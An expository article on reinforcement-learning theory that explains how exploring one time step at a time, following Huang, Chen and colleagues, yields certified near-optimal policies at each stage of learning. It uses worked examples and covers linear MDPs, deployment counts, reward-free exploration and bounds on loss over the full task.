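# Guarantees for intermediate policies in reinforcement-learning exploration that proceeds one time step at a time

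## Why a guarantee for the final policy says nothing about the policies before it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, revising its policy, or way of choosing actions, as it learns. For many learning algorithms, theorists have proved that the final policy is close to the best possible. Those proofs seldom cover the policies tried earlier, although these may affect real patients, pupils or customers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found a partial remedy. If the program masters the first time step of a task, then the second, and so on, it has at each point a policy that is provably close to the best on the steps mastered so far.

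### Episodes, policies and values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Take a tutoring program that gives a pupil a lesson of ten exercises. The state is the information the program has about the pupil, the action is the exercise it sets next, and the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that scores the pupil's progress. After each action, the environment draws the next state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, the action and the time step. An episode is one lesson from a fresh start. The horizon, H, is the number of time steps in an episode, which is ten here. Each time step is called a layer, and the layers are numbered 1 to H.

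A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the odds of each action, for every state and layer. Its value is the total reward one can expect from following it:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … up to layer H ], starting from s₁ = s and following policy π.

Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the value lies between 0 and H. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible. If the best policy for the lesson has value 8, a policy with value 7.6 is ε-optimal for ε = 0.5.

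The learner starts without knowing how the environment responds to its actions. To find out, it has to try unfamiliar actions, giving up the reward that familiar ones would have brought. A tutoring program that has never taught algebra before fractions cannot tell whether that order works until some pupils have tried it. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the early phase is the worst, because the learner knows least and chooses almost at random.

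### What PAC and regret bounds leave open

The shortfall in episode k, Δₖ, is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner runs in that episode.

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee concerns the learner's final policy. Steier (2025), in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs an ε-optimal policy after at most a stated number of episodes. For a task with S states, A actions and horizon H, that number grows as SAH³/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten states, four actions, a horizon of ten and ε = 0.5, the expression comes to 160,000 episodes, and the guarantee does not limit Δₖ in any of them.

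Some PAC bounds instead count mistakes, meaning episodes in which Δₖ exceeds ε. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) showed in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that such a bound does little to constrain a single policy. Each mistake may be as large as the task permits, and an algorithm can satisfy the bound while falling short of optimal by more than ε/2 in every episode. Many algorithms come close to doing so because they stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy.

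Regret is the sum of the losses Δₖ over all episodes so far. Good bounds on it grow as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Suppose that H = 3 and that the bound after 10,000 episodes is 300, an average loss of 0.03. The bound holds whether every episode loses 0.03 or 9,900 episodes lose nothing and 100 lose the full 3. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where frequent minor side effects and rare severe complications can add up to the same regret.

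Severe losses can also come late in training. Many low-regret algorithms add an exploration bonus to the estimated value of each action and then choose the action with the highest sum. The bonus shrinks as the learner gathers data about the action. But in several well-known algorithms it is roughly √(log T / n), where T is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state, so it grows slowly while the action goes untried. Suppose that in a one-step task, an action is 0.5 worse than the best and has been tried 25 times. After 100 episodes its bonus is about 0.43, too small to close the gap. After 10,000 episodes with no further trial, its bonus is about 0.61 while that of the best action is close to zero, so the learner picks the bad action again. The learner keeps returning to the bad action indefinitely, but less and less often, so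 the regret stays low.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a standard way to turn a regret bound into a statement about one policy, which is to pick one of the policies played at random. Its average shortfall is the regret divided by the number of episodes, 0.03 in the example above. Fewer than a third of the policies can then fall short by more than 0.09, so a random pick is within 0.09 of the best with probability at least two thirds. This guarantee applies to the random choice and does not identify which policies were good or when the bad ones ran.

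Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Policy Certificates* that the usual bounds cover performance over many episodes but do not bound it in any single episode during learning. They add that sharp drops in performance are common, for instance when the learner enters a part of the state space it has not seen before.

Uniform PAC, a stronger criterion, bounds the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε for every ε at once, so the learner must converge to the best policy. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that a uniform-PAC algorithm may still play a very bad policy at some late but finite point. They consider this intolerable in clinical trials, where patients should receive better treatments as data come in. Their criterion bounds Δₖ by a quantity that shrinks as k grows, and they prove that algorithms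 driven by optimistic bonuses cannot meet it at a near-optimal rate.

### When each policy serves a large batch of people

A bad policy in a simulated game wastes computing time, but Huang and colleagues had in mind settings such as hospitals, makers of teaching software and recommendation services. These organizations must test a new strategy internally for safety and practicality before using it, which takes time. Once in use, the strategy may reach a large population and quickly yield a lot of data.

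Huang and colleagues' model therefore counts deployments. In each deployment, the learner runs one fixed policy for a batch of N episodes before it can switch to another. N can be large, but the learner must choose it beforehand and keep it the same for every deployment. Earlier algorithms that rarely change their policy let the interval between changes vary with the data. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical because an organisation that needs weeks to prepare a policy cannot switch as soon as it has enough data.

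Each choice of policy matters more when the policy runs for a whole batch of episodes. With N = 10,000, a policy that falls short by 0.5 per episode loses 5,000 units of reward before it is replaced, and by then it has been applied to ten thousand people. Batches also mean that the people who approve a deployment need a guarantee, because they decide about one particular policy. A regret bound for the whole programme gives no figure for that policy, and a PAC guarantee gives one only for the last policy.

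Steier recommends PAC guarantees for cases like clinical trials, because a trial cannot assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. This argument holds for deciding whether to adopt the treatment the trial recommends, but it is weaker for the trial's participants, whose treatments come from the policies before the final one. A bound on each episode's policy is more relevant to them, and Steier's survey also covers methods that compute one.

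Learning may also stop early, because money runs out or a regulator intervenes. Huang and colleagues considered a standard bonus-based algorithm with large batches added. It reaches a near-optimal policy after the planned number of deployments, but if it is interrupted sooner, there is no guarantee about the best policy that could be extracted from the data collected so far. They note that in some applications, users would like to have a suboptimal policy that gradually improves while the algorithm is still running.

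### Counting only the first h steps

Many tasks have a natural order, so it makes sense to ask how good a policy is on the early steps alone. Medical treatment, for example, often comes in stages, and a patient whose first stage fails may refuse the next, so there is little data on the later stages until the early ones go well.

The truncated problem is the same task with only the rewards of the first h layers counted. The states, the actions and the workings of the environment stay as they were; the cut is a cut in time. The value of policy π in the truncated problem is

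V^π(s|h) = E[ r₁(s₁, a₁) + … + rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ], starting from s₁ = s and following π.

The best value any policy can reach in the truncated problem is V⋆(s|h). A policy π is ε-optimal for this problem if the difference V⋆(s|h) − V^π(s|h), averaged over the possible starting states, is at most ε. For h = H, this is ordinary ε-optimality. For smaller h, the actions in the tail, layers h+1 to H, do not affect this difference.

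A problem with three steps, two paths and no randomness illustrates the definition. The learner chooses path A or path B at the first step and has no further choice after that.

| Path | Pay at step 1 | Pay at step 2 | Pay at step 3 | Total, cut at step 1 | Total, cut at step 2 | Total, cut at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
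| Best choice | | | | A | B | A |

A is like a treatment that helps at first, then brings a difficult period, and ends in recovery. B is like one that eases the symptoms for a while and then stops working. The only decision is at the first step, and the better choice changes twice as the cut moves. A is better by 0.1 with the cut at step 1, B is better by 0.4 with the cut at step 2, and A is better by 0.6 over the whole task. For ε = 0.2, both paths are ε-optimal at the first cut, only B is at the second, and only A is at the third.

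### From tables to linear MDPs

The two-path problem fits in a small table with one entry for each pair of state and action, but most real tasks are too large for one. A patient's record, for example, can take more forms than a hospital has patients, so the learner will never see most states and has to apply what it has learned in some states to others.

The linear MDP is the simplest model in which it can do so with guarantees. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define it through d known features of each state and action, which form a vector φ(s, a) of length at most 1. In every layer h, both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in these features:

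rₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩ and Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(s′)⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The learner knows φ but not θₕ or μₕ. Jin and colleagues proved that in such a problem the value of each action is also linear in the features, whatever policy the learner follows afterwards. The learner can therefore estimate just d weights per layer, however many states there are.

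An ordinary table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair. *Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives the construction in an appendix. The vector φ(s, a) has a 1 in the slot for the pair (s, a) and 0 everywhere else, θ lists the rewards of all the pairs, and μ(s′) lists the probability of moving from each pair to s′. The inner product of φ(s, a) with θ is then the reward for (s, a), and its inner product with μ(s′) is the probability of moving from (s, a) to s′.

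The two-path problem has six pairs that can occur: choosing A, choosing B, being on A at step 2, being on B at step 2, being on A at step 3, and being on B at step 3. In that order, θ is (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0). The feature vector for choosing A is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and its product with θ is 0.6, as it should be. A single θ works for all three layers here because each pair belongs to only one layer.

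So a theorem about linear MDPs, such as Huang and colleagues', also covers every finite tabular MDP, but it may not give the tightest bound for them. Steier gives d³H⁴/ε² as the rate for a standard algorithm in linear MDPs. In the earlier example with ten states and four actions, d would be 40, and that rate requires 16,000 times as many episodes as the tabular rate, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

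### Three meanings of "acceptable during learning"

Before learning ends, a policy can be acceptable in the sense that it is ε-optimal in a truncated problem, meaning that it is near the best for part of the task. This standard is demanding because it compares the policy with the best that any policy could achieve, but it applies only to the steps before the cutoff.

Organisations often want the learner to do no worse than a baseline policy, such as the treatment already in use. Garcelon and colleagues formalise this as conservative exploration. After every episode k, the values of the policies run so far must add up to at least (1 − α)k times the value of the baseline, where α is the fraction of reward one is willing to give up. Because the condition applies to the running total, a single episode can still go badly. If the baseline is worth 1 and α is 0.1, the learner can run the baseline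 for nine episodes and then a policy worth nothing in the tenth. Huang and colleagues suggest a related condition that allows each new policy to be worse than the one before it by at most ε. They regard the right definition of safety in their setting as an open problem.

Safety in the sense of never violating a constraint is also different. Garcelon and colleagues separate it from their own subject because the constraints need not be directly related to reward. For example, a policy that never treats anyone respects a limit on the dose of a drug but may be worthless.

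Path B can satisfy one of these meanings but not another. It is exactly optimal with the cut at step 2. But if the treatment already in use is path A, B is worse than this baseline by 0.6 in every episode. And if the first step of B involves a dose above the limit, B breaks the rule each time it runs, and V(s|2) does not reflect the violation.

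## How exploring one time step at a time certifies a policy at each stage

Huang and colleagues' procedure works through the truncated problems in order. The learner first counts only the reward of layer 1 and deploys one policy after another until it has enough data to certify the latest one. It then does the same with the rewards of layers 1 and 2, and so on up to layer H. Each stage ends with a certified policy, and the last one is ε-optimal for the whole task.

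### One deployment, step by step

In the basic version (Algorithm 1 in the paper), the learner knows the reward function and must learn only how the environment moves from state to state. A deployment in stage h runs as follows.

1. Set the planned value of every state after layer h to zero.
2. Go backwards from layer h to layer 1. For each action, use the earlier episodes to predict the planned value of the next state, then add the reward and an exploration bonus. This sum, capped at H, is the planned value of the action. The policy picks the action with the highest planned value, which becomes the planned value of the state.
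3. In the tail, pick actions at random.
4. Run this policy for N episodes.
5. Compute Δ, which is twice the average total bonus per episode over layers 1 to h.
6. If Δ is below εh/(2H), certify the policy and go on to stage h+1, or stop if h = H. Otherwise stay in stage h and plan again with the additional data.

In symbols, and leaving out the cap, the planned value of action a in state s at layer j is

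Qⱼ(s, a) = rⱼ(s, a) + ⟨wⱼ, φ(s, a)⟩ + β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λⱼ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ).

The middle term is the prediction. The learner chooses the weights wⱼ by least squares, fitting ⟨wⱼ, φ⟩ to the planned values of the next states in earlier episodes.

The last term is the bonus. The matrix Λⱼ records how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space. It starts as the identity matrix, and every earlier episode adds φφᵀ for the state-action pair it visited at layer j. The square root is the norm of φ weighted by the inverse matrix, often written ‖φ‖_{Λⱼ⁻¹}, and it is small where the learner has plenty of data. The number β scales the bonus. This planning method comes from Jin and colleagues, who interpret the bonus as β/√m, where m is the effective number of samples in the direction φ.

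For an ordinary table, Λⱼ is diagonal, with the entry 1 + n for a pair visited n times. The bonus is then β/√(1 + n), which is β before the first visit and β/10 after 99 visits. The prediction is the sum of the planned values that followed, divided by 1 + n. This is slightly below their average, as if one extra visit had led to a state worth nothing.

When actions share features, data about one action reduce the bonus of another. Suppose d = 2 and the learner has 99 visits to an action with features (1, 0) and no other data. A new action with features (0.96, 0.28) has a bonus of about 0.30β, as if the learner had tried it ten times. An action with features (0, 1) still has the full bonus β.

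For example, suppose that β = 1, H = 4, ε = 1 and the learner is in stage 2. If every pair on the policy's path has 400 earlier visits, each bonus is 1/√401, or about 0.05. An episode collects two bonuses, so Δ is 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.20. The threshold is 1 × 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25, so the policy passes. Now suppose that half the episodes go through a pair at layer 2 that has only 24 earlier visits, so its bonus is 0.2. The average bonus at layer 2 rises to 0.125, which raises Δ to 0.35, above the threshold, and the policy fails.

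The learner computes Δ with the matrices it had before the deployment, so Δ measures how unfamiliar the policy's path was when the learner planned it. A policy that fails has led the learner to places where data were scarce, and the N new episodes add data there.

### A complete run on the two paths

The two-path problem from the previous section is small enough to work through in full. Path A gives rewards of 0.6, 0 and 1 at its three steps, path B gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only choice is at the first step. Let N = 10,000, β = 1 and ε = 0.2.

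| Deployment | Stage | Planned value of A | Planned value of B | Path run | Δ | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.50 | A | 2.00 | 0.033 | fail |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.50 | B | 2.00 | 0.033 | fail |
| 3 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.51 | A | 0.02 | 0.033 | pass: A certified for step 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.02 | B | 0.04 | 0.067 | pass: B certified for steps 1–2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.62 | 1.02 | A | 0.04 | 0.100 | pass: A certified for the whole task |

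At the start, both paths have a bonus of 1, and the learner runs A because its first-step reward is 0.1 higher. After 10,000 episodes, A's bonus has fallen to 0.01 while B's is still 1, so the learner runs B. By the third deployment, it has data on both and returns to A.

Deployments 1 and 3 run the same policy, but only deployment 3 passes, because by then the learner has tried B and can rule out that B is much better.

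Stages 2 and 3 take one deployment each because there are no further choices to explore and the earlier episodes had already continued to step 3. Their data still count because the matrix for a layer includes every visit to it, even from deployments in which the layer was part of the tail. In a task with real choices at every layer, random actions may leave much of the later layers unvisited, so later stages may take longer.

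The certified policies also need not build on one another, since the policy in this run changes from A to B and back to A.

### Why passing the test limits the shortfall

Huang and colleagues prove in Theorem C.6 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that passes the test is ε-optimal in its truncated problem. Their proof starts from the errors in the learner's predictions.

The learner predicts the planned value of the next state from a limited number of episodes, so the prediction may be wrong. With a suitable β, the error is at most one bonus for all pairs, all layers up to the cut-off and all deployments at once, with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The usual theorems about averages do not prove this directly, because they require a function fixed before the learner sees the data, and the planned value of layer j+1 depends on the same episodes as the prediction at layer j.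 Jin and colleagues had solved this problem by proving the bound for every value function that the algorithm could produce. Their solution requires a large β, equal to a constant times dH√log(dH/(δε)), which is about 138 times the constant for d = 5, H = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The two-path example can use β = 1 because nothing in it is random.

It follows that the planned value is an overestimate. After the cut-off, the planned value is zero, and so is the true value in the truncated problem. Now suppose that the planned values at layer j+1 are at least as high as the best achievable values there. At layer j, the prediction may be too low by up to one bonus, but the learner adds one bonus, so the planned values at layer j are also at least as high as the best achievable. Capping them at H does no harm, since no policy can earn more than H. Working back to layer 1 gives

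V⋆(s|h) ≤ V₁(s),

where V₁(s) is the planned value of the starting state. In deployment 4 of the two-path run, the planned value is 1.02 and the best achievable value is 1.00.

The overestimate lets us bound the shortfall using only quantities that concern the learner's own policy. The shortfall compares that policy with the best one, which the learner does not know and may never have followed. Since the best value is at most V₁(s), the shortfall is at most the gap between V₁(s), which is what the learner planned to earn, and what its policy actually earns.

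At layer 1, the planned value of the chosen action exceeds its true value for three possible reasons. The learner added a bonus, the prediction may be too high by up to another bonus, and the planned value of the next state may itself be too high. The excess at layer 1 is therefore at most two bonuses plus the expected excess at layer 2. The excess at layer 2 is at most two bonuses plus the expected excess at layer 3, and so on. At the cut-off, the planned and true values are both zero and the chain ends. The shortfall is thus at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses along the policy's own path:

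V⋆(s|h) − V^π(s|h) ≤ 2 E[ u₁(s₁, a₁) + … + uₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ], following policy π,

where uⱼ is the bonus at layer j and both sides are averages over the possible starting states.

The learner cannot compute this expectation, because it does not know the transition probabilities. It can, however, run the policy and take the average over N episodes, and this average is Δ. The test keeps Δ below εh/(2H), which is at most ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expectation, the expected sum exceeds Δ by at most

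2βH √( log(K/δ) / (2N) ),

where K is the maximum number of deployments. For this to be at most ε/2, N must be at least 8β²H² log(K/δ)/ε². The whole argument then fits on one line:

shortfall ≤ expected value of Δ ≤ Δ + ε/2 ≤ ε.

In the example with β = 1, H = 4 and Δ = 0.20, suppose K = 41, δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimation error adds at most 0.46, so the shortfall over the first two layers is at most 0.66, which is within the target of 1.

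The learner certifies a policy when it is the best one according to an optimistic plan and that plan contains little optimism along the path the policy takes. Certification does not depend on measuring the policy's reward or running it against a rival. Because no observed reward enters Δ, a policy can collect a lot of reward and still fail certification, as A did in the first deployment.

The learner also needs N episodes from a policy before it can compute Δ, so the policy has already served a full batch of people by the time it receives a certificate. After that, an organisation can keep using the policy with a known bound on its shortfall up to the cut-off. The guarantee holds for all stages together with probability 1 − δ, so the risks of error do not add up when an organisation relies on several certificates.

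### What the zero at the cut-off contributes

The learner sets the planned value after layer h to zero. This value is exact in the truncated problem because rewards after layer h do not count, although the learner may collect substantial reward there in the full problem. The backward calculation therefore starts from a value that has no error and requires no data.

Suppose the learner in the earlier example had instead planned for all four layers. Layers 1 and 2 have bonuses of 0.05, but the pairs on its path through layers 3 and 4 have not been visited yet, so each has the full bonus of 1. Twice the sum of the bonuses is 2 × (0.05 + 0.05 + 1 + 1) = 4.2. No policy can earn more than 4 in four layers, so a bound of 4.2 on the shortfall is uninformative. With the cut-off at layer 2, the bound from the same data is 0.20.

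The unexplored layers would also affect the choice of action. In a backward plan, the value at layer 3 feeds into the prediction at layer 2, which feeds into the prediction at layer 1. If the values at layer 3 consist mostly of bonuses, the learner chooses its first action largely because of uncertainty about later steps. With the zero in place, no estimate in the plan depends on a layer beyond h.

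The random actions after layer h do not weaken the certificate, because they have no effect on the states, actions or bonuses of layers 1 to h. Huang and colleagues pick these actions uniformly in their algorithm but note that any other rule would work.

The layers before h need attention again when the cut-off moves. Once the reward at layer h+1 counts, a first action that looked poor may become attractive, and it may lead through pairs that the learner has hardly visited. Δ therefore sums the bonuses of all layers from 1 to the new cut-off. If a policy fails because of a gap at layer 1, the learner fills that gap during stage h+1, without going back to stage 1.

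### How many deployments can fail the test

A certificate is useful only if the learner obtains it within a reasonable number of deployments. The proof so far would be correct even if the learner could fail the test indefinitely, but then it might never apply.

Suppose that a deployment in stage h fails. Then Δ is at least εh/(2H), and since it is a sum over h layers, at least one of them contributes ε/(2H) or more. This is why the threshold grows in proportion to h: each failure reveals a shortage of data of the same minimum size in at least one layer, whatever the stage. Expressed in terms of φ, the average of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ over the N episodes at that layer is at least

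q = ε² / (16H²β²).

Lemma 4.2 in the paper limits how often this can happen at any one layer. In the tabular case, a state-action pair with no visits has φᵀΛ⁻¹φ = 1. After a deployment sends 10,000 episodes through that pair, the value drops to 1/10,001. Each pair can therefore cause this only once, so it can happen at most d times in a layer with d pairs.

The count can exceed d because a deployment may reach a new pair in only a few of its episodes. Let q = 0.01 and N = 1,000, and suppose that 10 episodes visit a new pair. Those visits alone raise the average to 0.01, which is enough for a shortage. If the next policy visits this pair in every episode, the average is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the same pair causes a second shortage. Larger batches reduce these repeated shortages. With N = 100,000, the first deployment would have visited the pair 1,000 times at the same rate, and the average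 in the next would be only about 0.001, too low for a shortage.

For general features, Huang and colleagues track the determinant of Λ, which measures the total amount of data over all directions. In a table, it is the product of the numbers 1 + n over all pairs. Each shortage at a layer multiplies the determinant by at least Nq/(d log(1 + KN/d)). But after K deployments the determinant cannot exceed (1 + KN/d)ᵈ, since each episode adds a vector of length at most 1. If N is large enough for every shortage to produce real growth, comparing the two gives

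number of shortages per layer ≤ d · log(1 + KN/d) / log( Nq / (d log(1 + KN/d)) ).

The ratio of the logarithms falls towards 1 as N grows. For d = 5, K = 101 and q = 0.01, the bound is 17 shortages with batches of a million episodes and 9 with batches of ten billion. By the lemma, we can choose any constant c of at least 2 and find a batch size that keeps the number of shortages at or below c·d.

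This gives the number of deployments. By the end of stage h, the learner has had at most c·d shortages at each of the h layers, plus one successful deployment for each stage. The first deployment, for which there are no data at all, causes a shortage at every layer at once, so the sum counts it h times instead of once. Taking off the h − 1 repeats leaves c·d·h + h − (h − 1), so the certificate for stage h arrives by deployment

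c·d·h + 1,

and the whole procedure takes at most K = c·dH + 1 deployments.

When d = 5, H = 10 and c = 2, K is 101. The first certificate comes by deployment 11, the fifth by deployment 51 and the last by deployment 101. At one deployment a month, there is a certified policy for the first step within a year and one for the whole task within eight and a half years. Setting c = 6 allows smaller batches, but K rises to 301 and the first certificate may take 31 deployments.

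These are upper limits. The two-path run has six features and three layers, so its limit for c = 2 is 37 deployments, but it needed only five. Stages can also differ in length. A stage can end with its first deployment, and a later one can take more than its share if earlier stages left failures unused.

### Planning for all layers at once

The usual approach plans for the whole task from the beginning. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), does this before every episode. It uses the same predictions and the same kind of bonus, but it starts the backward calculation at layer H. The large-batch variant from the previous section is LSVI-UCB with N episodes per policy, and it has no guarantee if stopped early. By Lemma 4.2, it too needs a number of deployments proportional to dH.

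Working layer by layer therefore does not change the order of the number of deployments, but it does certify a policy at each stage.

An interruption can hurt, for example, in a ten-step task where the first action is a choice between left and right. Left gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to familiar states. Right gives no immediate reward and leads to a large region that the learner has not explored. A learner that plans over all ten layers may choose right in many successive deployments, because the bonuses in that region outweigh the reward of 1. If the money runs out at this point, the learner's latest policy gives up a sure reward to visit states that are still mostly unexplored.

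A learner that works layer by layer can also go right, once its cut-off is late enough for the unexplored region to count. But by then it has finished stage 1, and its certified policy for that stage goes left if ε is below 1. The organisation can go back to that policy, or to the one from the latest completed stage.

The all-layer planner's bonuses on the first h layers are not enough to give the same certificates, because the proof requires a policy that is optimal in an optimistic plan for the truncated problem. The all-layer planner instead chooses its policy to do well over all H layers. Its path through the first h layers may be well explored, with hardly any bonuses left, and still collect much less reward there than another path would.

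An interrupted all-layer planner may still have good data. One could use its episodes to plan for a truncated problem, then run the resulting policy for a batch to compute Δ. If the policy passes, the proof applies to it. But no bound like c·d·h + 1 guarantees when the data will suffice for the first h layers, because the planner may have used its deployments on later ones.

### Certifying policies for a reward chosen later

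Algorithm 1 needs the reward function from the start, but an organisation may not have chosen one yet. For example, a maker of teaching software might want to collect data first and decide afterwards how to weigh speed against long-term retention. In reward-free exploration, the learner gathers data without a reward function and later computes a policy for whatever reward function it receives.

Huang and colleagues' reward-free version builds on *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), whose algorithm uses the exploration bonus, divided by H, as a substitute for the reward. The learner then seeks out unfamiliar states for their own sake. Huang and colleagues add the cut-off, the batches and the test. In their Algorithm 3, the exploration phase, the learner plans for layers 1 to h with this substitute reward, runs the policy for N episodes and computes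 Δ as before. It moves on when Δ is below

εh / ((4H + 2)H).

Algorithm 4, the planning phase, takes the data collected so far, a reward function and a cut-off h. It sets the planned value after layer h to zero and works backwards with least squares and a bonus, as in Algorithm 1, but runs no further episodes. Theorem D.4 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the data available at the end of stage h are enough to compute an ε-optimal policy for the problem truncated at h. This holds for every reward function that is linear in the features and meets the usual limits on size. In the tabular case, this includes every reward function with values between 0 and 1.

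The test has to be stricter because the learner has not run the policy it will certify. In Algorithm 1, Δ comes from episodes of the certified policy itself. Here, the certified policy depends on a reward function that may not have been specified yet, and it may take a path that the learner has never followed in full. The learner must therefore ensure that no policy can collect large bonuses in the first h layers.

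It can do so because its exploration policies already try to collect as many bonuses as possible. The proof has three links:

- The shortfall of the computed policy is at most twice the expected sum of bonuses along its own path, by the same argument as before.
- That sum is at most the largest sum of bonuses that any policy could collect.
- The largest possible sum is at most 2H + 1 times what the exploration policy collects on average. The learner plans its exploration with optimistic estimates too, so it may miss the best path for collecting bonuses, but only by this factor.

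Together, these bound the shortfall by 2H + 1 times the expected value of Δ. The test keeps Δ below ε/(4H + 2), and Hoeffding's inequality adds at most the same amount for a large enough N. The expected value of Δ is therefore at most ε/(2H + 1), so the shortfall is at most ε.

The factor makes the test much stricter. With H = 10 and ε = 0.5, a policy in the last stage of Algorithm 1 passes if Δ is below 0.25. In the reward-free version, Δ must be below 0.012, which is 21 times smaller. The number of deployments is still at most c·dH + 1, but the batches must be larger.

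In return, the organisation has the certified policy before anyone acts on it. Its staff can examine the policy, compare it with policies for other reward functions and decide whether to use it. The policies that run during exploration lack this advantage because the learner chooses them for being unfamiliar, regardless of how well they serve the people involved.

Other planning methods can follow reward-free exploration. In *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), the learner builds a set of candidate policies, estimates the value of each from the data and outputs the one with the highest estimated value. Huang and colleagues also have a reward-free version that runs random mixtures of policies and needs only H deployments, under an additional condition on the task. After h deployments, Algorithm 4 can also compute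 an ε-optimal policy for the first h layers from its data.

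## What near-optimality on the first steps means for the whole task

A stage-h certificate covers only the first h layers, but patients and pupils go through all H layers. An organisation that adopts a certified policy early needs to know how much the policy could lose over a full episode. Huang and colleagues state a bound on this loss in an appendix without proving it, though the proof takes only a few lines.

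### A bound on the loss over a full episode

Let π be the policy certified at stage h. Let V⋆ be the best possible value over all H layers, V^π the value of π over all H layers, and V⋆(h) the best possible value in the problem truncated at h. All three values are averaged over the starting states.

The policy π is ε-optimal on the first h layers, so its expected reward there is at least V⋆(h) − ε. Rewards are never negative, so the remaining layers cannot lower this total. Therefore V^π ≥ V⋆(h) − ε.

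The best policy for the whole task earns at most V⋆(h) on the first h layers, because no policy can earn more there. In the tail it earns at most 1 per layer. So V⋆ ≤ V⋆(h) + (H − h). Subtracting gives

V⋆ − V^π ≤ H − h + ε.

Huang and colleagues print this inequality with the sign reversed, which makes H − h + O(ε) the least the policy can lose. This must be a misprint, because in the two-path run the policy certified at stage 1 is path A, which is the best policy for the whole task and loses nothing. Under the printed inequality, it would have to lose at least about 2.

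They also call the inequality equivalent to ε-optimality in the truncated problem, but the inequality can hold without ε-optimality. When the task is cut at step 2, path A is not ε-optimal for ε = 0.2, yet its loss over the whole task is zero, which is within the bound of 1.2.

For the earlier example with d = 5, H = 10, c = 2 and ε = 0.5, the bound develops as follows.

| Stage completed | Latest deployment at which it can end | Largest possible loss over the whole task |
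|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 51 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 91 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 101 | 0.5 |

Each stage lowers the bound by exactly 1 and may take ten deployments. The early bounds rule out little, since no policy can lose more than the best policy earns. If the best ten-exercise lesson is worth 8, a tutoring program that earns nothing still satisfies the bounds for stages 1 and 2. The bound first rules out some policies at stage 3, which may come more than two and a half years after the start at one deployment a month.

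### Why the certificate implies no better bound

Suppose that H = 10 and the learner's only choice is between left and right at the first step. Both paths give a reward of 0.5 per step through step 6. After that, left gives 1 per step and right gives 0.

Over the first six steps, both paths are worth 3, so both are exactly optimal and either could be the certified policy. Over the whole task, the left path is worth 7 and the right path is worth 3, so a policy that goes right loses 4, which is H − h. If the right path also yields ε less reward during the first six steps, it is still ε-optimal over those steps and loses 4 + ε over the whole task, the most the bound allows.

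This loss can occur even without a tie between the two actions. If right gives 0.01 more reward than left at the first step, a learner with enough data will choose right at stage 6 and lose 3.99.

Huang and colleagues use hard tasks with a similar structure to prove how many deployments any algorithm needs. Every action in these tasks gives a reward of 0.5 until the last layer, where the reward is 0 or 1. All policies are therefore exactly optimal in every truncated problem before the last, so a certificate from an earlier stage doesn't help identify the best policy. The loss in these tasks is small only because the probabilities of a final reward of 1 differ by ε.

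A policy can also lose reward through what it does after the cut-off. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) gives a comparable bound for a task with no end, in which each round's loss counts γ times as much as the previous round's. If the loss in each round is at most L, a policy that is optimal for the first T rounds loses at most Lγ^T/(1 − γ) more than the best policy. The paper shows that this bound is tight using two options, one with no loss in any round and the other with a loss of L in every round. A policy that picks the first option for T rounds and the second ever after loses the full amount, which it could have avoided by staying with the first.

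It helps to separate these two sources of loss. Let W(s) be the most that any policy can earn in the tail when it starts the tail in state s. Then

The gap V⋆ − V^π is at most the sum of three terms: ε, the average W under the best policy minus the average W under π, and the average W under π minus what π earns in the tail.

The first bracket is the loss from arriving in the wrong state, and the second is the loss from acting badly from there. In the left-right example, the whole loss of 4 comes from arriving in the wrong state, and no action after step 6 can recover any of it. In the discounted example, the whole loss comes from the later actions.

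Huang and colleagues' basic algorithm picks random actions in the tail, which adds to the second bracket. Suppose each tail layer offers ten actions, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0. Random choice then averages 0.1 per layer, so over four remaining layers the policy loses an average of 3.6 compared with choosing the best actions. An organisation can reduce this loss by using a better rule in the tail, which leaves the certificate intact. To reduce the loss from arriving in the wrong state, it would have to change the certified actions.

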